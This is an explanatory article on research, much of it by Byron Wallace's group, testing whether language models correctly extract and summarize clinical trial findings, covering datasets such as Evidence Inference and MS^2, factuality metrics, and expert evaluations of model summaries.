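# Byron Wallace on the factuality of language-model summaries of medical evidence

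## Trial reports, systematic reviews and the Evidence Inference dataset

Byron Wallace, a computer scientist at Northeastern University in Boston, works on the computer processing of medical literature. With students and physicians, he has tested whether language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce new text, report the results of clinical trials correctly. The practical motive is that far more trial reports are published than any doctor can read. DeYoung, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence Inference 2.0*, put the number at more than 130 a day.

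Most of this work concerns randomized controlled trials (RCTs), which assign patients by chance to a treatment or a comparison, such as a placebo, and measure the difference in outcome. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so researchers can credit the treatment with a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. They call such a difference statistically significant. A single trial can still mislead if it is small or flawed. A systematic review therefore collects all trials on one clinical question and states what they show together. Cochrane is a leading publisher of such reviews. Reviewers usually define the question by four elements, known as PICO: the population (adults with migraine, say), the intervention (a new tablet), the comparator (a placebo) and the outcome (migraine days per month).

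Many systematic reviews contain a meta-analysis, which pools the trials' results into one estimate. In the simplest version each trial i contributes its own estimate of the effect, θᵢ, with a weight wᵢ equal to one divided by the variance of that estimate. The pooled estimate is then

θ = (w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₖθₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ),

so that more precise trials, which are mostly the larger ones, count for more. Yun, Pogrebitskiy and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Extracting Numerical Results from Randomized Controlled Trials with Large Language Models*, use the example of remdesivir, an antiviral drug, in patients with COVID-19. A Cochrane review had found four trials that counted deaths up to day 28. The measure was the odds ratio: the odds of dying with the drug divided by the odds of dying without it, so that a value below 1 favours the drug. Yun and colleagues recalculated the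 review's result from counts that GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, had extracted from the trial reports, and the four trials came out at 0.63, 0.71, 0.98 and 1.10. The one at 0.98 had over 5,400 patients and carried 78% of the weight. The pooled figure was 0.92, the same as the Cochrane reviewers' own, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.07. Since that interval includes 1, the trials together do not establish that remdesivir prevents deaths, whatever a reader of the 0.71 trial alone might think.

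### Faithful summaries and correct conclusions

A summary of medical evidence can be unfaithful to its source, or it can be faithful and still reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose that, according to a trial report, a new tablet did not significantly change the number of migraine days, but a model summarizes the report as showing that the tablet reduced them. That summary is unfaithful because the report does not support it, and anyone who has the report can catch the mistake.

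Now suppose the model receives five trials of the tablet. Two small ones found fewer migraine days, three large ones found no difference, and a meta-analysis of all five shows no effect. The model writes: "Two trials found that the tablet reduces migraine days." The input supports every word, so the summary is faithful, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the tablet works. To catch the mistake, someone must weigh all five trials properly or compare the summary with a reference conclusion, meaning the conclusion that a systematic review's human authors wrote. If the model had received only the two favourable trials, no one could have detected the mistake from its input alone.

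Researchers use "factuality" for both properties, so a factuality score is hard to interpret without knowing which one the study measured. Both depend on the more basic skill of extracting a single result from a single paper.

### One article, one question

*Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (2019), by Lehman, Barzilay, Wallace and a fourth author, turned that skill into a test called Evidence Inference. The model receives the full text of an article about an RCT, about 4,200 words on average, and a short prompt that names an intervention, a comparator and an outcome. The prompt omits the population because a trial rarely studies more than one. The model must give the evidence direction, which is whether the article reports that the intervention significantly increased, significantly decreased or did not significantly change the outcome relative to the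 comparator. It must also mark the passage that supports its answer.

The right answer depends on the prompt as much as on the article. One trial in the dataset compared infliximab with a placebo, and the article reports no significant difference in dysmenorrhea (period pain) but a significant increase in painkiller use. In the dataset, 67% of the articles have at least two prompts with different answers. A program that picks up the general tone of a paper, or looks for words like "improved", will get many of these prompts wrong. The labels also don't show whether a result is good or bad, since an increase in painkiller use and an increase in survival get the same label.

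The researchers hired 16 doctors through Upwork, a freelancing website, and split them into separate groups for three steps. A doctor from the first group read an article, wrote up to five prompts that could be answered from it, and gave the answer and a supporting passage for each. A doctor from the second group independently answered the same prompts and marked supporting passages. Doctors from the third group then checked the work of the first two, rejecting 6.7% of the answers and 7.1% of the passages. The resulting dataset had 10,137 prompts on 2,419 articles. Doctors found the relevant passage in the abstract only 40.5% of the time, so the abstracts alone would not have been enough.

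Agreement among the doctors, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. This includes the checkers, who could see the answers; without them, agreement was 0.86. Even doctors needed some training to judge the direction of a result from a trial report this consistently. In a pilot, three doctors reached 0.58 on 93 prompts. After individual feedback, they reached 0.84 on the same prompts and 0.75 on 113 new ones.

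The task was hard for the models of 2019. Lehman and colleagues scored them by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a classifier's answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds. They averaged F1 over the three directions. Always answering "no significant difference", the most common label, scored 0.195. A set of hand-written rules, which picked the sentence with the most words in common with the prompt and looked for a p-value in it, scored 0.354. The best neural network scored 0.520.

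The network's main difficulty was finding the right passage. When the researchers gave a network the passage that the doctors had marked, F1 rose to 0.739. A plain network given only the prompt scored 0.472, higher than the same network given the article as well (0.440). Some kinds of treatment produce significant results more often than others, so a network can partly predict the result from the prompt alone. The best network processed the whole trial report but scored only about five points higher than the prompt-only network.

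The networks' attention weights are consistent with this. Attention gives each word of the input a share of influence on the answer. Even networks that the researchers had first trained to concentrate on the marked passages put less than 14% of the total weight there, and their ability to tell relevant words from irrelevant ones fell sharply once training moved on to the final answer. The 20-odd points gained by supplying the passage are better evidence, because attention weights are only a rough guide to what a network uses.

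A year later DeYoung and colleagues released version 2.0, with 12,616 prompts on 3,346 articles. They also replaced the single network with two models, both built on a language model pretrained on scientific papers. One scores every sentence of the article for relevance to the prompt, and the other predicts the direction from the top-scoring sentence alone. F1 rose to 0.780, and to 0.851 with the right passage supplied. The older network stayed at 0.514 on the enlarged dataset, while the new pair reached 0.763 when trained on the old data alone, so nearly all the gain came from the better models rather than the extra prompts.

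Finding the right sentence was still a problem, though a smaller one. Without the prompt, the pair's score fell to 0.510, but when it was given the right sentence, it scored about 0.80 even without the prompt. The pair therefore needed the prompt mostly to find that sentence. Where the doctors saw a significant decrease, the pair answered "significant increase" 16% of the time, which is about the worst mistake it could make for a patient. Errors in the labels may explain some of the shortfall, since the doctors who checked the second group's answers judged them to be 90% accurate.

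### Extracting findings from single papers now

Those scores are now out of date. *Beyond Topical Similarity* (2026) still uses Evidence Inference 2.0 to test programs that retrieve evidence, but most researchers have moved on to harder versions of the task. Models now get most single findings right when the question is precise. Their remaining errors come largely from choosing the wrong result among several similar ones in the same paper, a milder form of the old search problem.

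Wallace's group made the task harder in two ways. *Jointly Extracting Interventions, Outcomes, and Findings from RCT Reports with LLMs* (2023) removed the prompt, so a fine-tuned language model had to work out from the abstract which treatments and outcomes the trial compared, as well as what it found. The model beat the previous best system by about 20 points of F1. Yun and colleagues then asked for numbers instead of the direction of an effect, because a meta-analysis cannot pool results reported only as "significantly increased". They took 120 trials from Evidence Inference and recorded the figures behind each result. For an outcome that either happens or does not, such as death, these were the number of events and the group size in each arm. For a measured quantity, such as weight, they were the mean, standard deviation and group size in each arm.

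GPT-4, the strongest model they tried in 2024, got all four numbers right for 65.5% of the yes-or-no outcomes and all six for 48.7% of the measured ones. It sometimes produced numbers that weren't in the article, took figures from the wrong time point or comparison, or missed simple inferences, such as that 40 patients in two groups probably means 20 in each.

How much such errors matter depends on their size and on the weight of the trial they affect. In the remdesivir meta-analysis, GPT-4 got all four numbers right for only two of the four trials. For one of the others, it returned a number of deaths and a group size for the treated patients that had no basis in the report, but that trial carries about 1% of the weight. For the large trial, the right numbers had to be calculated from the text, and GPT-4's error was too small to matter. The pooled odds ratio still matched the Cochrane reviewers'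 figure. This is the reverse of the migraine example, since the conclusion was correct even though the extraction was unfaithful to its source. The test was lenient, however, because there were only four trials and one of them dominated the result.

Pronesti, Lorandi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Study-Level Inference from Clinical Trial Papers via Reinforcement Learning-Based Numeric Reasoning*, measured more systematically how extraction errors affect results. They had models extract the numbers, then calculated the effect and its confidence interval by formula and used the interval to determine the effect's direction. On 413 results from the dataset of Yun and colleagues, GPT-4 reached an F1 of 0.653, while a far smaller model they had trained by rewarding correct numbers reached 0.764. Of GPT-4's extraction errors, 44% changed the direction of the result, compared with 28% of the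 small model's.

Their study also qualifies the lesson of 2019. On 30 questions from Cochrane reviews, they gave four language models only the passages they needed, and the best F1 was still 0.68. The sample is small, but their explanation is plausible: the wording of a passage often does not settle the conclusion, and reaching it requires a calculation.

The newest figures are much higher. *MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on 195 trial results from ten systematic reviews, and counted a result as recovered only if every number in it was correct. Codex CLI, a general-purpose agent program, recovered 84.6% of them. The paper's own system, which adds fixed rules and checks each number against its source, recovered 87.2%. Both ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model not among the strongest of its time, so better results are probably possible. These figures are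 only loosely comparable with GPT-4's, because the trials differ and nearly nine in ten of the 195 results were of the easier yes-or-no kind.

In one of the errors they traced, a rival system was asked for deaths within 90 days in a stroke trial but gave deaths in hospital. It reported 42 of 178 patients versus 44 of 174, when the correct figures were 68 of 177 and 71 of 171. The wrong numbers also come from the trial, so a check that only tested whether they occur in the source would miss the error.

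*Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis* (Tan and D'Souza, 2026) reports less favourable results. Tan and D'Souza tested GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3-VL on 52 papers from five fields, all of them studies of statistical associations rather than RCTs. The models averaged an F1 of about 0.70 when asked for a single fact, such as the sample size, but scored 0.00 when asked for complete records linking both variables, the statistical method, the conditions and the effect size. The zero should not be given much weight, because it is hard to reconcile with the recall (the share of right answers found) of 0.32 to 0.45 that they report elsewhere for the same task. The type of error is more informative. In about a fifth of the wrong answers to the two most demanding extraction questions, the model had found a real pair of variables but attached it to the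 wrong analysis.

The most favourable result comes from *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a study led from the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. Experts and models answered a long questionnaire on 24 papers about a virus that may cause breast cancer, with three experts assigned to each paper. Adding the answers of GPT-5 or the cheaper GPT-5 Nano to the experts' answers made no statistically significant difference to the level of agreement. These models, which date from August 2025, therefore differed from the experts about as much as the experts differed from one another. However, the papers were not about drug trials, and many of the questions required judgements about a study's quality, so the result cannot be converted into a score on Evidence Inference.

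Part of the same study does bear on it directly. The human evaluator had noted 13 contradictions inside the papers. Working from full papers, GPT-5 caught one of them. Working from just the sections that contained the contradictions, it caught 12. The researchers blame the limits of the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, but they had picked models whose windows could hold a whole paper. It looks more like the trouble of 2019 again, where a model can interpret a passage it fails to single out. (GPT-5 also found five contradictions that the human evaluator had missed, though in two other instances it made one up or misread the paper.)

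Because these results are so uneven, the word "extraction" needs to be used as carefully as "factuality". Challener and O’Horo (2026), in *Comment on “Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System”*, object to a reported accuracy of 100% for OpenAI's model o3. The model had filled in seven fields, such as theme, time and place, from the first 10,000 characters of each article. None of the fields covered an effect or a group size.

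### Checking whether two texts report the same finding

Lehman and colleagues built their dataset to help reviewers get through articles, but a classifier trained on it can also be used to check summaries. The classifier takes any text and a prompt, and returns the direction of the finding. For the prompt "tablet, placebo, migraine days", it may return "no significant difference" for a Cochrane review's conclusion and "significantly decreased" for a model's summary. The two texts then disagree on the finding, even if they share almost every word. Comparing a summary with the trial report that the model received tests whether the summary is faithful, while comparing it with a reference conclusion tests whether it reached the right answer. Delta-EI and findings-JSD, metrics made for summarizers of systematic reviews, use this comparison, and later tests of synthesis use the same kind of classifier.

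The check is coarse because it ignores the size of an effect and how certain it is, and the classifier also makes mistakes. A summary of a few sentences contains little text to search, so the 0.851 that DeYoung and colleagues got with the right passage supplied is probably a better guide to the classifier's accuracy than the 0.780 they got without it. Even at 0.851, the classifier gets about one text in seven wrong, and every comparison requires it to classify two texts. A mismatch on a single summary therefore proves little, but the rate of mismatches over several hundred summaries can show which of two systems follows the reviewers' conclusions more closely.

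## Summarizers trained on systematic reviews: the 2020 Cochrane study and MS^2

The abstract of a Cochrane review ends with a short "Authors' conclusions" section. A model can learn to write this section from the abstracts of the trials in the review. In *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs*, Wallace, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 4,528 Cochrane reviews for this purpose, with about ten trials each, and used 3,619 of them for training.

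Wallace and colleagues used BART, a language model that its developers had pretrained to restore damaged text, such as text with missing words or shuffled sentences. They first trained most versions of it to write the abstracts of about 60,000 trial reports from the full text. They then trained every version to write the reviewers' conclusions, which average 75 words.

BART accepts only 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and ten abstracts of about 245 words come to more than twice that. By default, the researchers filled the input with the titles first, then with sentences from the beginnings and ends of the abstracts. They also tried two aids, sorting and decoration.

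Sorting puts large, sound trials into the input first. RobotReviewer, a program Wallace built earlier with a colleague and Iain Marshall, a doctor at King's College London, estimates each trial's number of patients and the probability that the trial is at low risk of bias. The trials are then sorted by the product of these two estimates. A meta-analysis also favours large trials, but sorting is much cruder, because a trial that doesn't fit in the input gets no weight and the model can treat the rest as equals.

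In decoration, separate programs put special markers around the phrases that describe the population, intervention and outcome, and around the "punchline" sentence that states the main finding. The punchline finder was trained on the passages that doctors marked for Evidence Inference, so decoration locates the relevant passage before the summarizer starts.

### One doctor's ratings

A doctor hired through Upwork rated five systems' summaries for 100 reviews, without knowing which system had produced each one. The doctor judged relevance and fluency first, then saw the reference conclusion and scored the summary's agreement with it from 1 to 5. "Factuality" in this study therefore means agreement with a reference conclusion, and a summary could score badly just because the decisive trial did not fit in the input.

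| System | Fluent (of 100) | Moderate or strong factual agreement (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 90 | 40 |
| BART with extra practice on trial reports | 97 | 34 |
| The same, with decoration | 96 | 54 |
| The same, with sorting | 93 | 46 |
| The same, with both | 88 | 47 |

Nearly all the summaries read well, but even the best system agreed with the reviewers only about half the time. In one example, the Cochrane authors concluded that inhaled antibiotics "probably" improve lung function in cystic fibrosis, but said they could not pool the trials to estimate by how much. The model wrote that inhaled antibiotics "are effective" against the lung infection.

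Decoration raised the mean factuality score from 2.92 to 3.46, and sorting raised it to 3.33. Both gains are statistically significant but slightly overstated, because the baseline was the version of BART with additional training on trial reports, and that training had, if anything, made the summaries less accurate. Compared with plain BART, decoration increased the number of accurate summaries by 14 rather than 20.

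A more serious weakness is that the counts rest on one person's ratings. Marshall, a co-author of the study, rated 50 summaries of ten reviews to test three candidates for the job. The researchers rejected two who gave high scores even to summaries that plainly contradicted the reference. The third reached a kappa (an agreement score on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha) of 0.535 with Marshall on factuality. But when Marshall later rated the summaries of ten more reviews, kappa was 0.04, and his scores were 1.62 points higher on average.

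The two doctors disagreed most often about references that reported a lack of reliable evidence but hinted at a small benefit. The instructions did not make clear whether a summary that mentioned only the lack of evidence agreed with such a reference or missed half of it. Marshall re-examined the large disagreements and found most of them reasonable. Both doctors scored decoration above the baseline, although the difference on the 20 reviews that Marshall rated (3.35 against 3.70) could be due to chance. The ranking of the systems is therefore more reliable than the counts, which would have been much higher with Marshall as the rater.

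### Findings-JSD

Collecting the ratings cost nearly $2,000, too much to repeat for every new version of a model. ROUGE was no substitute, because the five systems had almost identical scores, between 0.265 and 0.269, and a summary's ROUGE score did not significantly predict the doctor's factuality score (p ≈ 0.18).

The researchers therefore built an automatic measure, findings-JSD, from a pair of classifiers trained on Evidence Inference. The pair estimates the probability that the reference reports a significant difference rather than no significant difference, and does the same for the generated summary. The last step compares the two sets of probabilities, P for the reference and Q for the summary, by their Jensen-Shannon divergence:

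JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M),

where M is the average of P and Q, and each sum runs over the possible findings. If the classifier gives a significant difference a probability of 0.9 in the reference and 0.8 in the summary, the divergence is about 0.01. With 0.9 and 0.2 it is about 0.28.

Summaries with higher divergence got lower factuality scores, but the relation was weak, though statistically significant. Findings-JSD accounted for 5% of the variation in the doctor's scores (R-squared = 0.05) and did not significantly distinguish decoration from the baseline (p = 0.40). Its design explains some of this. Findings-JSD merges increases and decreases into one category, so a summary in which a drug raises mortality would match a reference in which it lowers mortality. It also has no category for weak evidence, which is where the doctors disagreed. The ratings were also too noisy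 for any automatic score to match them closely.

### MS^2: more reviews and a finer measure

DeYoung, Beltagy and colleagues (2021) introduced a larger dataset in *MS²* (Multi-Document Summarization of Medical Studies). Wallace is not an author, but they thank him for feedback in the acknowledgements. The first author, Jay DeYoung, was his co-author on Evidence Inference and did the work during an internship at the Allen Institute for AI. MS² contains 20,000 reviews and the 470,000 studies they summarize. The reviews come from the whole biomedical literature, and the studies include observational ones as well as RCTs.

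Most of these reviews have no separate conclusions section, so the researchers had to find the target sentences. Five annotators sorted 3,000 sentences from 220 abstracts by function, and a classifier trained on those labels picked out the sentences about the treatment's overall effect in the remaining abstracts. Its F1 on those sentences was 0.774, and it often mistook the result of a single study for the overall effect. For the test set, people checked all 4,519 target sentences and corrected 1,109. Nobody checked the training targets, which presumably contain errors at a similar rate.

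To label the findings, programs tagged the interventions and outcomes in each review's abstract and paired every intervention with every outcome. A classifier adapted from Evidence Inference then gave each pair an evidence direction, once for the review and once for each of its studies. Only 53.8% of the study labels matched their review's label. DeYoung and colleagues take this as a sign of how often the input studies conflict, and some clearly do. In one review of chemotherapy after lung cancer surgery, one study reported longer survival and another reported no benefit.

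About 45% of the labels would match by chance, given how common each label is. Outright contradictions are also much rarer than the 53.8% figure suggests. Where a review reported an increase, 53% of the study labels were "no change" and only 10% were "decrease". Small trials often find nothing significant on their own even though pooling them reveals an effect, and the classifier had to label pairs that a study may never have examined.

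DeYoung and colleagues also revised findings-JSD into Delta-EI, which distinguishes increases from decreases. For each pair of intervention and outcome, it takes the square root of the divergence between the reference and the generated summary, and it averages the results over all pairs. If the classifier is certain that the reference reports an increase and the summary a decrease, then P is (1, 0, 0), Q is (0, 1, 0) and M is (½, ½, 0), with the directions in the order increase, decrease, no change. Each half of the formula contributes ½ ln 2, so the divergence is ln 2, about 0.69, and its square root is about 0.83. Two identical findings score 0. If the classifier is always certain, a summary that agrees with the reference on half the pairs scores 0.42. Delta-EI counts a missed effect as heavily as a reversed one, because a certain "no change" against a certain "increase" also scores 0.83.

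*Overview of MSLR2022* (Wang, DeYoung and Wallace, 2022), which describes a competition on both datasets, reports a score of 0.451 for the BART model trained on MS^2. Read literally, that is agreement on slightly less than half the pairs. But a model trained on the Cochrane reviews instead scored 0.441 on the same test, better than any model trained on MS^2. The overview also includes a mock summarizer that copies the review's background section, which states the question but contains little about the answer. It scored 0.502 on Delta-EI, and on one form of ROUGE it beat the trained BART model (0.268 against 0.263). Part of the trouble is that many pairs are meaningless combinations, which the classifier tends to label "no effect" in both texts, diluting the real differences.

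### What the summaries claimed

The human check in MS^2 is easier to interpret. For 150 reviews, annotators compared the main finding of the generated summary with that of the reference. They labelled a finding "increase" if the treatment had a positive effect on the outcome, and they could also record that the evidence was insufficient. They agreed 86% of the time on the 50 reviews that two of them labelled. Seventeen references made no statement about efficacy, which left 133 reviews.

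| Finding in the generated summary | Reference: increase | Reference: no change | Reference: decrease | Reference: insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase | 56 | 3 | 1 | 19 |
| No change | 13 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Decrease | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Insufficient evidence | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Unreadable, off topic or no finding | 8 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 82 | 5 | 7 | 39 |

The summary matched the reference in 67 of the 133 cases. A program that wrote "the treatment works" every time would have matched 82, because that many references reported a positive effect.

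The last column, which covers the 39 cases where the reviewers had found the evidence insufficient, is the most worrying for a patient. Five of the model's summaries conveyed this, and 19 reported a positive effect. One review found "initial evidence" for "some" physical interventions after spinal cord injury, and the model wrote that such interventions are effective in improving muscle strength and function. The training targets may have encouraged this. The researchers kept sentences about the effect and dropped those about the quality of the evidence or the need for more research, so the model was trained on fewer expressions of doubt. DeYoung and colleagues judged it premature to put such a system into use.

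Five years after those results, models newer than BART still have this problem. When Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave 24 models the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews, the strongest chose the reviewers' answer about 62% of the time. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, set a harder task, in which systems had to find the evidence on the open web with the Cochrane review itself filtered out. They split each conclusion into single facts and calculated F1 from precision (the share of a system's facts that the review supports, with a penalty for contradictions) and recall (the share of the reviewers' facts that the system covers). The best of eight systems scored 0.337, and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411. The reviewers' own conclusions scored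 0.95 when graded as if a system had written them.

These scores can't be compared with the 67 of 133, because a system loses points for every fact it omits and every trial it fails to find. The errors can be compared, however. Depending on the system, between 45% and 84% of the conclusions contradicted the review on at least one fact. Jung and colleagues also examined 20 logs in detail and found failures of synthesis in 18 of them, such as overstating "very uncertain" evidence, but failures in search or the choice of sources in only six.

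### TrialsSummarizer

Wallace's group tried to turn the 2020 work into a tool. *Automatically Summarizing Evidence from Clinical Trials* (Ramprasad, McInerney and colleagues, 2023) describes TrialsSummarizer, a prototype that searches a database of trial reports for a given condition, treatment and outcome. It ranks the matching trials by size and estimated quality and passes the top five to a summarizer trained on the Cochrane dataset.

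The program's main novelty was a way to check the summary. A standard model mixes all its input together, so a reader who doubts a word has to go through every abstract. For a query about the flu drug oseltamivir, the standard version wrote that there was no consensus on the best dose, although the input did not state this explicitly. The alternative version processes populations, interventions, outcomes and punchlines separately. Each produces its own prediction of the next word, and the model blends the four predictions with weights that show which one counted most. If the user clicks on "effective", the program displays the punchlines it used for that word.

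This helps with faithfulness, but it does less to make the conclusion correct. The prototype wrote that chloroquine was effective against COVID-19. A user who noticed the error could choose a template with the opposite conclusion and have the model fill in the details, but the user would then be doing the synthesis. Tracing a word to its source also cannot reveal what the sixth trial found. The two versions had F1 scores of 0.518 and 0.527, close to guessing, on the automatic test of whether summary and reference both report a significant effect. Ramprasad and colleagues judged both models inappropriate for use in medicine because the models introduced unsupported statements. They put a prominent warning on the interface and had not tested the tool with users.

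### Automatic metrics against human judgement

The competition on the two datasets had ranked its entries by ROUGE, Delta-EI and a similar automatic score. In *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (2023), Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues, including Wallace and DeYoung, tested whether those rankings agreed with human judgments. Two annotators with biomedical training compared 597 summaries from six systems with their Cochrane references. They answered narrow questions, such as which direction of effect each text reported and how strong the claim was.

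The annotators agreed well on direction, with a kappa of 0.85 for the references and 0.78 for the generated summaries. They agreed much less on the strength of the claim in the references, where kappa was only 0.30. This is consistent with the difficulty in the 2020 study, which used a single factuality score for both direction and strength.

The metrics had almost no relation to these judgements. The correlation with agreement on direction was 0.007 for ROUGE and −0.060 for Delta-EI, a distance measure that would need a strongly negative correlation to be useful. The one clear exception was a new metric that counts shared populations, interventions and outcomes. It correlated at 0.358 with the annotators' view of whether the two texts addressed the same question, but at only 0.033 with agreement on direction.

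The automatic metrics and the annotators ranked some systems in nearly opposite order. The system with the best ROUGE and Delta-EI scores was the one the annotators ranked last of the six on direction, and the annotators' top system was fifth on Delta-EI. With only six systems, this may be partly luck. For instance, the plain BART baseline was first on Delta-EI over the full test set but last on the sample that the annotators rated. A researcher who chose a system by these metrics would learn nothing about its accuracy on direction, though the results don't show that the metrics reliably reverse the ranking.

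People can miss the direction too. When five raters simply chose which of two summaries better reflected the reference, their combined ranking followed fluency and topic, but not whether the summaries agreed with the reference on direction.

Wang and colleagues also traced some of the conclusions to the training summaries. Certain seven-word phrases appeared in up to 70% of a system's summaries. Up to 90% of the long repeated phrases also occurred in the training summaries, and almost none occurred in the trial abstracts the model was summarizing. Some of these phrases state a conclusion, such as "there is insufficient evidence to support the use". A model that repeats this conclusion will often be right because the conclusion is common, just as the prompt-only network of 2019 could partly predict a result without the article. Using these phrases also raises a model's ROUGE score, since the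 human authors use them too.

Language models now do some of this judging, with better results. In *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization* (2025), GPT-4's factuality scores correlated with human scores at 0.55, while several purpose-built factuality metrics still correlated only weakly. These scores compared summaries with the papers' abstracts, so they measure faithfulness. To measure agreement with a Cochrane review, Jung and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini to decide whether the review supports, contradicts or does not mention each fact. Its average kappa with two doctors was 0.51, and the doctors' kappa with each other was 0.52.

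## Expert judgements of GPT-3 and plain-language summaries

BART had to train on thousands of finished reviews before it could write a conclusion. GPT-3, a much larger language model from OpenAI, could summarize a text on request, without examples. Shaib, Li and colleagues (2023), including Wallace and Marshall, tested text-davinci-003, then the newest version of GPT-3, in *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)*. They relied on readers with medical training rather than automatic scores to judge how accurate its medical summaries were.

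### Summaries of single trials

The researchers collected the abstracts of 100 RCTs published after the model's release in November 2022, so the model could not have seen them in training. The model wrote a technical summary and a plain-language summary of each abstract. The prompt for the plain-language summary asked for language a fifth grader could understand. Three annotators hired through Upwork each rated how faithful all the summaries were to the abstracts.

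The experts rated most technical and most plain-language summaries as coherent, useful and accurate about the key results. Most mistakes were minor, and the model omitted information more often than it misstated it. It most often omitted the sample size, which was missing from the technical summaries of 41 articles. The next most common omission, one or more outcomes, affected eight.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the plain-language summaries had more errors than the technical ones. According to the main text, they had slightly more errors and fewer omissions, but an appendix puts their errors lower. The main text is the better guide to errors, because the appendix seems to count something else. Its tables list the reasons annotators gave for calling a part of the trial underspecified, and nearly all of those reasons are omissions. There are 57 for the technical summaries and 13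 for the plain ones, but 41 of the 57 are missing sample sizes, a category that the plain-language table doesn't have. Without them, the totals are 16 and 13.

In one of the paper's sample outputs, simplification substantially changed the findings of an abstract that compared a blood pressure target of 120 with one of 140. Among patients with coronary artery disease, the lower target did not reduce cardiovascular events, but fewer patients died (hazard ratio 0.60). Strokes may have become more common in those who had had a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, though the estimate was very imprecise. The technical summary included the deaths and kept the uncertainty about strokes. The plain-language summary omitted the deaths, stated the increase in strokes as fact, and ended with advice that people with the disease not lower their blood pressure too much.

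### Summaries of many trials

For the second experiment, Shaib and colleagues used 50 Cochrane reviews. In about 41% of them, the abstracts were too long for the model to process together, so the researchers split the task into two stages. The model first summarized each abstract separately, using the technical prompt. The researchers then gave it those summaries and asked what could be concluded from the evidence on the review's topic. Three new annotators judged whether the summaries supported the model's answer and whether the answer agreed with the reference conclusion.

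The inputs supported most of the final summaries, but fewer than half agreed with the reference. The model's summaries also reported a benefit more often than the Cochrane authors did. In a review of felbamate, an epilepsy drug, two of the three trial abstracts described the drug as safe and effective. The third reported no significant reduction in seizures but suggested that the drug had a strong effect once another medicine's level was taken into account. The model's summary described felbamate as "effective and safe", but the Cochrane authors had found "no reliable evidence" to support its use.

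Shaib and colleagues suggest that copying may explain both results. In over 70% of the summaries, at least a quarter of the sentences closely matched a sentence in the input. A model that copies the conclusions of some trials will usually be faithful to those trials, but it has not weighed them against the others. Copying also doesn't guarantee faithfulness. In one of the paper's examples of a close match, the abstract linked betamethasone, a steroid given in pregnancy, to reductions of 19% in the variation of the fetus's heart rate, 49% in its body movements and 85% in its breathing movements. The model kept all three figures but attributed them to dexamethasone, another steroid given in pregnancy, and called the effect beneficial.

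Copying is a plausible cause of the disagreement with the reference conclusions, but another may be that the model had less information than the Cochrane authors. They read full trial reports, rate the trials' quality and often pool their numbers, while the model had only its own summaries of the abstracts. The felbamate reviewers cited methodological deficiencies, the small number of studies and differences in how the trials measured outcomes. A careful doctor with the same three abstracts could hardly have judged the methods, and might also have been too favourable. But limited information doesn't fully explain the disagreement, since the model left out the third trial's non-significant result, which was in its input.

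The two-stage procedure probably made things worse. The first stage used the same prompt that had often produced summaries without the sample size, so in the second stage the model may not have had the information to give large trials more weight. The annotators also checked the final text against the first-stage summaries, not the original abstracts. If the first stage misreported a trial, the final summary could repeat the mistake and still count as supported. A fairer test of synthesis would have included conclusions written by doctors from the same abstracts, also compared with the reference.

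Shaib and colleagues concluded in 2023 that language models' summaries of medical literature should not yet directly inform care. They advised checking even the single-trial summaries. The warning holds whether a model reasoned badly or lacked the full reports, because a wrong conclusion does a patient the same harm either way.

### Summaries of finished reviews and single papers

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization*, gave text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT the abstracts of 53 Cochrane reviews with the authors' conclusions removed. The reviewers had already done the synthesis, so the input contained the combined results and often a judgement of their quality. Six specialists, one for each medical field, rated the summaries.

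When ChatGPT received only a review's objectives and main results, fewer than 10% of its summaries had factual inconsistencies, and the specialists considered fewer than 10% potentially harmful. It did worse with the whole abstract, which suggests that the extra text distracted it. Some mistakes were serious. One summary described atypical antipsychotics as effective against psychosis in dementia, though the review had found a negligible effect. Tang and colleagues measured faithfulness to a review, so their error rate isn't comparable with the disagreement that Shaib and colleagues found. Still, the low rate fits the idea that models have much more trouble drawing a conclusion from trials than putting a finished result into words.

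The specialists also rated the human-written conclusions, and the rate of "fabricated" statements was 28%, higher than for the models. Tang and colleagues warn against taking this figure at face value because the specialists had only the abstract to check against. One apparent fabrication, about how severe the patients' narrowed arteries were, was supported by the full review. Human-written conclusions can therefore seem unfaithful when they draw on material the checker hasn't read, and a model's summary can similarly seem wrong because the model was given less to read than the reviewers had.

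In a newer comparison, a language model scored better than clinicians at summarising single papers. Guthmann, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model versus Clinician Written Summaries of Research Papers*, compared summaries by Microsoft Copilot, running a GPT-4o-class model, with 24 that clinicians had written for the journal *American Family Physician*. Two raters found errors in 2 of Copilot's summaries and 9 of the clinicians'. On a 13-item checklist, Copilot averaged 12.1 and the clinicians 10.6. Part of that gap reflects the choice of checklist items, since the clinicians lost points most often on background and limitations, which a writer may leave out to save space. The sample is also small. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and there is little reason to expect stronger models to do worse at this task.

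### FactPICO

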